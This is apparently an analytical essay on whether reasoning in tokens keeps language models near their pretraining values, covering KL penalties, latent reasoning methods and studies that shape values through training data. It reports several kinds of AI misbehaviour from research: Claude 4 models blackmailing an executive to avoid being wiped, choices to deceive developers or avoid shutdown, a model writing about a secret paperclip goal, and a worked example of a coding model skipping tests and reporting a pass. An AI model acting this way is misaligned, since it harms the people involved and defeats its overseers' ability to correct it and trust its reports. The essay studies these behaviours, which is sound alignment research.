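The KL penalty is the only one of the four ingredients whose formula contains the base model. Let y be a complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning, and r(y) its reward. Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of producing y, and π(y) the probability after training. The usual goal is to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

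The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from π to π₀, and β sets its price. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the first equation leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

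The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is π\*. The trained model is thus the base model with each attempt's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) uses the same identity, but its β is the inverse of the β here.

Suppose a coding model can either run slow tests or skip them and report a pass. The base model skips them 1% of the time. The checker can't detect this, and skipping earns 1 more unit of reward because it saves time. Training multiplies the odds of skipping, which start at 1 to 99, by exp(1/β). The probability of skipping rises to 2.7% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2, and 99.6% at β = 0.1. With no penalty, it approaches 100%. In every case the model writes ordinary tokens with ordinary meanings, and only how often it writes "skip" changes.

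Restricting reasoning to a vocabulary, without a penalty, therefore can't keep it close to the model's pretraining values. The restriction gives each step a familiar input, removes small numerical errors and caps the bits per step. But it doesn't favour one sentence over another, and the vocabulary can express any plan a person could write down. Even the KL penalty forbids very little. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, it completely rules out only responses to which the reference model gives zero probability, and language models usually give every token some probability.

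Decoding does make the penalty easier to apply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual estimate for each token: β times the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to it. Developers can add this up over all the tokens in the reasoning. Coconut's latent steps have no probabilities to compare. Developers could instead penalise the distance between its vectors and those of a reference model, but they would have to choose how to measure distance, and vectors that are close by that measure might not represent similar thoughts.

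### What the penalty holds in place

A KL penalty adds up token by token, so it restrains some changes much more than others. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes this argument about models trained to agree with the majority of their own answers. Changing the whole chain of reasoning incurs a penalty at every step, so training tends to concentrate the change in the final answer, which is only a few tokens long.

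If a model goes from a 1% chance of skipping the tests to certainty, the penalty rises by ln 100, or about 4.6 units, before multiplying by β. A slight change of style that adds 0.01 units per token raises it by 10 units over 1,000 tokens. The penalty could therefore keep a model's prose almost unchanged while letting a decision in the middle of it reverse. It should work better against semantic drift spread over many words than against value drift at a single choice.

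The effect of a KL penalty also depends on its direction. *ARMOR* (2026) studied models that further optimisation was making worse. The usual form of KL penalises a model for producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, but not for abandoning outputs that the reference model would have produced. A model can therefore narrow to a few shortcuts that the reference model already used, with little penalty, and lose other sound ways of reasoning. Raising β to 1 penalised all changes, including useful ones.

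This side effect is unavoidable with a penalty on all behaviour. If the option with the 1% starting probability were a correct proof technique instead of a way to avoid the tests, it would also rise to only 2.7% at β = 1. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the reference model is sometimes wrong and β is above zero, the best policy under the penalty is less accurate than it could be. Developers who want the highest score therefore have a reason to weaken the penalty, whatever they think of the base model's values.

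*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that to get within ε of the best possible reward, the weight β on the KL penalty must shrink roughly in proportion to ε, which leaves the model free to move far from the base model. The paper also constructs a simple problem in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to find a best response. Basic reinforcement learning then makes that response exponentially rare for a long stretch of training, even as the average reward rises. A KL penalty toward the base model pushes back strongly only after the response has become rare.

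Their remedy is to keep replacing the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so that each round can use a strong penalty and still make progress. Under the hypothesis this is much less comforting, because a moving reference limits how fast the model changes but not how far it ends up from where it started. With β = 1, each completed round multiplies the odds of skipping the tests by about 2.7. Five rounds take the probability from 1% to 60%, and ten take it to 99.6%.

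### How often developers use it

A KL penalty was a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer. According to the textbook, a model trained without the penalty may exploit errors in the second model's scores. When a program checks the answers instead, there are fewer such errors to exploit, and many developers have dropped the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, calls leaving it out common practice and gives two reasons: the model can change more freely, and training stayed stable without it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

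*Learn from the Gap* (2026) likewise notes that many recent projects omit the penalty, and explains that clipping makes it less necessary. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. Like a moving reference, it limits the change in each update but not the total change. With a relative limit of 20% per update, a token that starts at 1% probability could in principle reach 95% after 25 updates.

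*Pushing the Error Frontier* (2026), a November paper on training agents for long tasks, still penalises departures from a frozen reference. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), adding a KL penalty made no noticeable difference to how often the model succeeded during training. That experiment tracked only success, so the penalty may have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. In one setting in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, removing the penalty made training collapse when rewards were rare.

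That last penalty, however, had nothing to do with pretraining, because the models started from scratch and the reference was the recent copy that had generated the training attempts. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a moving reference, to stop a model from shortening its reasoning so quickly that it forgets how to reason. So a KL penalty reported in a paper may not keep the model near its base model. Even a frozen reference is often a model that developers have already fine-tuned on chosen examples, as in *Pushing the Error Frontier*.

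In DeepSeek's newer models, the reference for the KL term is a set of models already trained with reinforcement learning, so the term pulls the final model toward the results of that training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own reinforcement learning. It then trained the final model to minimise a weighted sum of KL divergences to more than ten of these specialists, on text that the final model produced. If a specialist had learned to skip tests, this stage would tend to pass on the habit. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same broad recipe and no new training algorithm.

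All these examples come from open models and academic work, so developers of closed models may do something different. Still, the examples suggest that many current reasoning models decode every step to tokens but are trained without a lasting penalty for diverging from the base model.

Even without a penalty, the base model can still influence the result of training through its starting probabilities. In the mathematical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training without a KL term collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start. If honestly repairing the code and editing the tests earned the same reward, and the base model was much more likely to repair the code, training would make it even more likely to do so. This advantage comes from the starting probabilities, not from decoding, and it disappears once editing the tests reliably earns more reward.

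## Which values does a model get from pretraining?

A KL penalty and a base model's starting probabilities both favour whatever the base model already tends to do. Whether that is reassuring depends on those tendencies, and a base model has no single set of them, because it is trained to continue many kinds of text, including sermons, ransom notes, court judgments and stories about murderous robots.

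### One model, many characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write many characters. In one example, a base model from the AI company Anthropic completes a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, for a job reference. David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know it. If the story opened differently, the model could have David step aside instead.

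This picture can be put as a formula, with x for the text so far, y for the continuation and k for the kind of character in it:

p(y | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) p(y | k, x)

The text so far sets the weights p(k | x). Suppose a story's opening leaves a 5% chance that the clerk is a thief. The next sentence mentions that he keeps a second set of books, which is twenty times more likely in a story about a thief than in one about an honest clerk. The odds move from 5:95 to 100:95, so the model now assigns a probability of about 51% to his being a thief, although its parameters haven't changed.

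*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's "alignment prior" as the range of good and bad behaviour it draws on when told to act as a particular character. In this sense, a pretraining value belongs to a character in a situation, such as an AI assistant about to be shut down. According to Marks and colleagues, later training mostly refines one character, the Assistant that users talk to. The hypothesis therefore needs to specify which character's values the reasoning is supposed to stay close to.

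### How researchers measure values

One method is to ask the model for its views. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked each model 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify each answer's stance as supportive, opposed or neutral. Other researchers offer the model two actions and compare the probabilities it gives them, which works better for small models that hedge or refuse when they write freely.

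*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared models by asking questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranking the possible answers by probability. Meta's Llama models leaned toward words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Google's Gemma models leaned toward words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained versions already differed in this way, so two models that both learn from human text can start out with different values.

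A third approach is to examine hidden states. Psychologists who follow moral foundations theory sort moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a separate direction for each of five kinds in all seven base models it examined. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through its first 36,000 training steps and found that the layout of these directions had largely settled by step 5,000.

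These results show that models learn moral distinctions early in pretraining. But a model needs the concept of cruelty to write both cruel characters and those who condemn them, so these results don't show which values it favors. The directions used to measure moral concepts can also track other things. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that the direction for moral goodness in several models, including base models, correlated with the directions for correct grammar and high price. A researcher who used such a direction to compare two models' values might partly be measuring differences in grammar.

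*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measured how closely models match human behaviour in a large collection of psychology experiments. Base models matched people better than versions with further training, and the gap was wider in newer generations. The gap was among the largest on reasoning tasks, where people rely on shortcuts and further training rewards correct answers, so some of the departure from human behaviour is presumably an improvement.

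### Changing what a model reads about AI

The clearest evidence that training text shapes behaviour comes from experiments that change the text. Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added about 1% of synthetic documents to the ordinary text, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. These documents described AIs facing high-stakes choices and behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

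The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
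|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most of the AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the first model looks closer to indifferent than hostile. The stories of bad behaviour had a small effect that didn't extend to new scenarios. The stories of good behaviour had a large effect that also appeared in new scenarios, although the researchers had written about 2,800 documents for each scenario in the first column.

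All four models then went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and preference training, which raises the probability of preferred answers over rejected ones. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

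These are short multiple-choice tests of small models that had no reinforcement learning on reasoning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. Between pretraining and reasoning training, one copy was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On more realistic conversations, the first two copies scored about the same on all but two tests, and each did better on one of those two. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three had similar average scores.

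All three copies reasoned in words before they answered, but this did not make the differences between the documents they were trained on affect their behaviour in realistic tasks. The documents may never have influenced such behaviour, however.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each reflection commented on the preceding text in light of a written set of principles. They trained one three-billion-parameter model on these reflections from the first token, and another on the same reflections only in the final stage of pretraining. They then fine-tuned both models in the same way.

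On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the early model chose the risky, misaligned option 19 percentage points less often than the late model. The early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late model ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models not trained on the reflections. In a smaller pair of models, trained on a fifth as much text, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points.

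Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit by adding their documents at the end. Those documents described the test scenarios closely, which may be why adding them late was enough. The result from Minder and colleagues is probably the better guide for values that have to extend to unfamiliar cases, but it comes from one set of training runs.

Their early model also showed that values from pretraining can have little effect after fine-tuning. Its advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning examples were written in the same voice as the reflections. With ordinary examples, the model became an Assistant that drew much less on the character it had learned in pretraining.

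### Documents and stories for Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies a misbehaviour that Anthropic had found in its own models. In a fictional scenario, an AI that reads a company's email learns that an executive plans to wipe the AI and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the executive.

The researchers considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded behavior like this, but concluded that the main cause was that Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations. In a situation where it could act on its own, the model therefore fell back on its pretraining and continued the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude.

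If that diagnosis is right, training on different stories should help. The researchers trained base models on fiction about AIs that behave admirably and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. None of the stories targeted blackmail. After a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. Some of the stories described a character's inner monologue as it set boundaries or kept calm in a difficult conversation, and adding about 12,000 of these reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

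Other experiments used example conversations. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted a similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the best transcripts about temptation.

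This is evidence that written moral reasoning can influence what a model does in quite different situations. But the reasoning was in the training examples, as explanations addressed to users, and the researchers produced those examples with the model's private chain of thought turned off, so a model that reasoned in vectors could be trained on them too.

Training on stories about well-behaved AIs improves behaviour, but that doesn't prove that stories about hostile AIs caused the bad behaviour, either. OpenAI found that documents about badly behaved AIs sometimes improved behaviour too, so part of the benefit may come from making the subject more prominent in the model, whether the AIs in the stories behave well or badly. Training on an equal number of stories about hostile AIs would help separate the two explanations.

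The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks designed to make the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their documents to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards it.

### What later training leaves in place

Values can change quickly after pretraining. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on a different set of examples made it more likely to support immigration. Preference training usually changed stances less, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to data in which the preferred and rejected answers tend to express similar values. When the two answers expressed contrasting values, preference training could also change a model's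 stances.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the data more tightly. They fine-tuned three base models on survey questions that divide two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the share of answers from each group. Models that answered directly gave the majority group's answer more often than the training examples did. When the models wrote out reasoning first, their answers matched the mix in the examples fairly closely. This is a modest point in favour of written reasoning, but the match was to the fine-tuning data rather than to pretraining values, and the effect might come from the extra randomness of sampling a longer text.

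Preferences from pretraining can also persist. Christian and colleagues trained reward models, which learn to score answers as people would, from Llama and Gemma with identical data. The difference between the two over "freedom" and "love" shrank early in training, then leveled off. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 human comparisons, and even that many did not close the gap with a third family, Qwen. Pretraining values can therefore enter reinforcement learning through both the model being trained and the reward model that scores it.

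That persistence depends on what the later data contains. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer. When the rules conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

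The two versions were hard to tell apart in conversation. Both showed knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit, so a questionnaire would have missed the change. Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence. One model still quoted the charter in its chain of thought but chose the cheaper crew anyway.

### What an anchor to human text would preserve

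If decoding to tokens did keep a model close to its pretraining values, it could keep the model close to blackmail in the email scenario. Using every word in its ordinary sense, one model that chose blackmail wrote that it was in "an ethical gray area" and then argued that its goal of serving American interests justified the threat.

A KL penalty has the same limitation. If both actions earn equal reward, the best policy under the penalty is the base model itself, so a base model that blackmails in 65% of runs would still do so in 65% of runs after training, however strong the penalty.

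Stories about AI make this worse, because they contain villains that the model can imitate when it plays an AI. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a common example in writing about AI takeover. They think it extremely unlikely that Claude's later training had encouraged that goal, so it most likely came from the pretraining corpus.

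Developers can change the values a model gets from pretraining, as the experiments with synthetic documents show. Language models wrote those documents to a developer's specification. As a corpus includes more of this kind of text, "pretraining values" refers less to the norms of human writing in general and more to the norms a developer chose to add.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that even this mixture is safer than norms with no human source, because the bad characters in human text are at least familiar. Researchers could recognise blackmail or a drive to make paperclips, guess which stories it came from and write better ones. The corpus also contains many decent characters for later training to select, and people have long experience of judging which traits go together in a person. An aim that arose only because it helped to earn rewards might have no counterpart in any story,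 in which case nobody would know what to look for.

This is a reason to prefer human norms, but not to prefer reasoning in tokens, because a model that switches to reasoning in vectors after pretraining starts with the same characters. Anthropic worries that AIs trained longer and more intensively after pretraining will become less like the characters in their pretraining text. That worry applies whether or not they decode each step to a token.

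## Do continuous thoughts move a model away from its pretraining?

If decoding keeps a model close to its pretraining, a model that reasons in vectors should move away from it. Experiments find that continuous reasoning can give a model unfamiliar input, which makes it repeat itself or lose accuracy. But in the most direct comparison, models trained on ordinary tokens changed more than models trained on continuous ones, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The continuous tokens in that comparison were still built from words, though, and the researchers didn't measure the models' values.

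### Why a fed-back hidden state is unfamiliar

In pretraining, a model's bottom layer receives only token embeddings. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the layer is trained on 100,000 vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions, and not on any of the points between them.

Training pushes a final hidden state to give the right next token the highest score, which it can do without resembling that token's embedding. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the embeddings of "102" and "112" were (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the model used these same embeddings to score tokens. A hidden state of (5, −2) would score 5 for "102" and 2.8 for "112", which gives "102" a probability of about 90% if there are no other tokens. But this hidden state is about seven times as far from the embedding of "102" as the two embeddings are from each other.

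Smaller models usually use the token embeddings to score tokens, so their hidden states point roughly toward likely tokens. Larger models usually use a separate matrix for scoring, so they lack even this loose connection.

Zhang and colleagues fed hidden states back into QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, without retraining it. The model solved none of the problems in a 30-question maths contest or a set of coding tasks, and it always ran to the 32,768-token limit. An equal mixture of the five most likely tokens did almost as badly, scoring 6.7% on the contest. Soft tokens, which weight each token's embedding by the token's probability, scored 73.3%.

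Soft tokens still led to some representational drift, and in long chains the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The problems it got right tended to need shorter chains, which ended before this could happen. Stopping the reasoning early raised the score by three problems, to 83.3%. Ordinary sampling scored 76.9%.

### Collapse as latent steps increase

Training can teach a model to use its own hidden states as input, but that training can fail. Coconut is a method that feeds the model's final hidden state back in as input. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Coconut on school maths problems and gradually increased the number of latent steps. Accuracy generally rose up to four steps, but with five, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%.

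The researchers compared working and collapsed models using two distances. With z₁, …, z_K for the latent vectors and μ for the average of all the token embeddings, these are

- the average of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ over all pairs of latent vectors, and
- the average of ‖zₖ − μ‖ over all latent vectors.

| Model | Distance between latent vectors | Distance from the centre of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 latent step (two vectors) | 20.30 | 36.20 |
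| 2 latent steps | 23.46 | 28.82 |
| 4 latent steps | 27.56 | 27.83 |
| 5 latent steps, working | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| 5 latent steps, collapsed | 4.21 | 39.39 |
| After the SIM-CoT remedy | 32.81 | 29.80 |

In the collapsed model, the vectors had become nearly identical. Wei and colleagues decoded them into their most likely tokens and found mostly numbers and hardly any operators such as plus or minus, so the model had kept the quantities in the problem but lost the operations to apply to them.

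Wei and colleagues also take the larger distance from the vocabulary as a sign that the vectors had lost their connection to words, but this is weaker evidence. The model with one latent step worked, yet its vectors were almost as far from the vocabulary's centre as those of the collapsed model. The centre is also just an average, so a vector can be close to it without being close to any token. Drift from the vocabulary accompanied the collapse, but these figures don't show that the drift caused it.

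The remedy was to tie each vector to a written step. During training, a second network had to write out the first step of the solution from the first latent vector alone, the second step from the second vector, and so on. Its errors then adjusted the vectors through gradients:

L = λ₁ × (error in writing out the steps) + λ₂ × (error in the final answer)

After training, the researchers discarded the second network, so the finished model reasoned entirely in vectors. With this method, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% it reached with written reasoning. A one-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 33.2% to 42.2%, far below its 58.4% with written reasoning. Training stayed stable with eight latent steps.

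This counts against the premise that only decoding could keep a latent reasoner near human text, because human-readable text shaped the vectors during training and the model didn't need to decode anything while it reasoned. However, the written steps were bare equations such as "12 × 3 = 36", so the vectors stayed close to arithmetic notation, which contains no norms about how to behave.

### Pulling the vectors back toward words

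Other researchers change the vector itself before feeding it back. Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, mix a hidden state h with a soft token s:

z = αh + (1 − α)s

They prove that this brings the input closer to the vocabulary. Let M be the set of all weighted averages of token embeddings, and let m be the point in M nearest to h. Both m and s are in M, so the mixture αm + (1 − α)s is too. The difference between z and that mixture is α(h − m), so the distance from z to M is at most α times the distance from h to M. With α = 0.6, for example, mixing reduces the distance by at least 40%.

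The table shows average accuracy on four sets of maths problems, for Llama models of three sizes.

| Model size | Written reasoning | Coconut | Soft tokens | Hidden state mixed with soft token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29.9% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 50.5% | 50.3% | 44.5% | 52.4% |
| 8 billion | 61.7% | 41.5% | 66.0% | 70.3% |

Coconut did about as well as written reasoning at three billion parameters and much worse at eight billion. The largest model is the only one of the three with separate matrices for embeddings and scoring, which fits the idea that the mismatch causes trouble. The hybrid has other advantages. It writes ordinary text and adds latent steps only where the model's confidence is low, and the 8-billion-parameter version includes a small extra network to translate between the two spaces. But when Liu and colleagues removed the mixing stage, average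 accuracy fell by 23.5 points in the largest model and by 8 in the middle one, so mixing seems to matter more where the mismatch is larger.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues added soft tokens to Coconut's hidden states in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 36.7%.

The proof concerns where a vector lies and doesn't cover what the model does with it. M contains every possible blend of words, including some that no one could interpret, so a vector inside M could still represent something with no counterpart in human text.

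*ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states most clearly that discrete tokens prevent drift. It argues that without tokens to anchor the reasoning, errors accumulate from one latent step to the next and lead to "semantic drift", meaning that the vectors lose the content of the reasoning. This is a different problem from a model changing what it uses words to mean.

Their solution is a regularizer in the strict sense. A KL penalty needs probabilities, which Coconut's vectors lack, so the model draws each latent vector from a normal distribution. The penalty keeps this distribution close to a second one, computed from an image of the matching written step. So developers can penalise drift in a latent reasoner if they design the reasoner to allow it. But this penalty pulls the model toward the worked solutions in its training set, and protecting pretraining values would require pulling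 it toward the base model.

### Finding ordinary reasoning in the vectors

If latent reasoners had developed a way of thinking far from anything in human text, ordinary solutions should be hard to find in their vectors. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) looked for such solutions in GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained with Coconut and with CODI. CODI is a related method in which the latent reasoner learns to match the hidden states of a copy that reasons in writing.

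In one test problem, the model must work out how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The researchers listed the ten top-ranked tokens for each latent vector. In GPT-2 with Coconut, "30" appeared near the start, "40" later and "70" at the end. These are the results of the three steps in the standard solution, in order.

They automated this search across a whole test set. A program worked backwards from the answer, checking that each step's result appeared among the favoured tokens and that the numbers it came from appeared earlier. It found a complete correct solution in 93% of the problems that GPT-2 with Coconut got right, and in between 65% and 71% of those that each of the other three models got right.

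For these figures, the program could take numbers from the question as well as from the vectors. When it could use only the vectors, the figures fell to 65% for GPT-2 with Coconut and to between 8% and 17% for the others, which mostly stored the results of steps without the numbers that went into them. Chance doesn't explain the matches, because when the researchers searched for solutions to other problems of the same length, they found at least one of five only 2% to 8% of the time.

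A number can appear in a vector without playing any part in the calculation, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed the questions. If a vector stands for 3 × 10 = 30, then changing three crosswords to four should change its favoured number to 40. They tried three such changes for each step of 460 problems. In GPT-2 with Coconut, they could assemble a full solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass the test for at least one change, and for 67% if it had to pass for all three. They found such solutions much less often when the model's answer was wrong.

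This is fairly strong evidence that these models compress ordinary arithmetic instead of replacing it with something alien. The main reservation, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise, is that both methods train on written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, or from rewards alone, might be much harder to read. Size may also matter. The share of Coconut's solutions they could verify was up to 49 points lower with the larger Llama model than with GPT-2, although CODI showed no such drop.

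The same study found that, on two sets of logic puzzles, latent reasoners almost always gave the same answer with all their latent steps removed. Models that reasoned in writing needed between 47% and 98% of their steps before their answers settled. Because the latent steps had so little effect on the puzzles, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions only in the maths problems. Any study of drift in latent reasoning needs a similar check, because latent steps that don't affect a model's output can't cause it to drift.

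### Pretrained models treat a mixture mostly as one word

Soft tokens might also move a model away from its pretraining. In principle, a model given a mixture of "102" and "112" could follow both possibilities at once, which researchers call superposition. Ordinary text never gives the model a mixture as input, so a model that learned to do this would work somewhat differently from how it did in pretraining.

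*LLMs Are Single-Threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B. At each step, it compared the model's next prediction after a soft token with its predictions after the most likely token alone and after the second most likely token alone. The soft token and the most likely token led to almost the same prediction. The second most likely token often led to a prediction about as different from the soft token's as the measure allows.

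They then built mixtures of 60% one token and 40% another. In the first two or three layers, the model's hidden states showed signs of both continuations. In later layers, the continuation of the 60% token took over.

Reasoning in soft tokens therefore resembles always choosing the most likely token. Across eight benchmarks, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model averaged 71.5% with soft tokens, 71.6% when it always chose the most likely token and 78.5% with ordinary sampling. These results conflict with the small gains that Zhang and colleagues reported. Wu and colleagues' figures are probably more reliable on the small maths contests, because they averaged 32 attempts at each problem, while Zhang and colleagues reported results for their best stopping settings.

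Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, reached the same conclusion by replacing single soft tokens with the most likely token. The hidden states before and after the change had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. This is partly because the soft tokens were, on average, only about as mixed as a blend of 95% one token and 5% another. Such light mixing may also explain why Zhang and colleagues got good results from probability-weighted mixtures and very poor ones from equal mixtures.

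To test real mixtures, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues blended random tokens in equal parts and gave them to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its predictions became concentrated on a few tokens in the last layers, no matter how many tokens were blended, while those of a copy with random weights stayed spread out. The researchers conclude that pretraining biases a model toward committing to one token. The comparison with random weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because an untrained network would probably make spread-out predictions after a single token too. But the conclusion fits the results with 60:40 mixtures.

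They also trained small models from scratch on puzzles about finding a path through a network. A two-layer model solved 94.5% of the puzzles with latent steps and 13.8% without them, and its vectors gave weight to several possible next moves at once. By contrast, a pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut on a version of this puzzle solved 99% with latent steps and 96.6% without them. It seemed to find the answer in one pass and then copy it through the remaining steps.

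Pretraining only partly explains the difference. A twelve-layer model trained from scratch also did no better with latent steps than without them, which suggests that larger models find shortcuts. A small model that first learned the puzzle in tokens still developed superposition afterwards, so practice with discrete tokens doesn't always prevent it.

These results complicate the hypothesis because some of the pull toward words comes from the pretrained weights and persists when the model stops picking tokens. A pretrained model given soft input mostly continues as if it had read a word. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to use soft tokens with an existing model, but it also makes soft tokens a weak test of what happens when a model reasons outside language. Further training could also weaken the pull.

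### Training on soft tokens and on ordinary ones

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) trained the same models with reinforcement learning on soft tokens and on ordinary ones, then compared how far each version had moved from its starting point.

Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ from each other, so that training can favour the better ones. With ordinary tokens, the differences come from sampling. Soft tokens involve no random choice, so the same question always produces the same reasoning. Butt and colleagues therefore added random noise to each input:

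uₜ₊₁ = Σₖ pₜ(k) e(k) + σε

Here ε is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution, and σ sets the noise to about a third the size of a typical embedding. The noise also gives every attempt a probability. If ū is the input without noise, the log-probability of the noisy input u is −‖u − ū‖² / 2σ², plus a constant. Training can then make the inputs that led to correct answers more probable, as it does with words. Unlike Coconut, this method doesn't need written solutions to learn from, and it let the models reason for hundreds of soft tokens.

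The researchers used Llama models with three and eight billion parameters and a Qwen model with three billion. They trained the smaller Llama on three sets of maths problems and the other two models on one set each, with three runs of every version. A program rewarded correct final answers. They also tried a variant called fuzzy tokens, in which nearly all the weight falls on the most likely token, so each fuzzy token is an ordinary word embedding with noise added.

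All three methods produced similar accuracy in maths when the models always chose the most likely token. Butt and colleagues also tested the models on HellaSwag (finding the sensible continuation of an everyday scene), ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) to look for side effects outside maths. The table shows the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer. A higher number means the model gave the correct answer a lower probability.

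| Model and training problems | Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary tokens | Soft tokens | Fuzzy tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, competition maths | HellaSwag | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| | ARC | 2.86 | 3.19 | 2.92 | 2.88 |
| | MMLU | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
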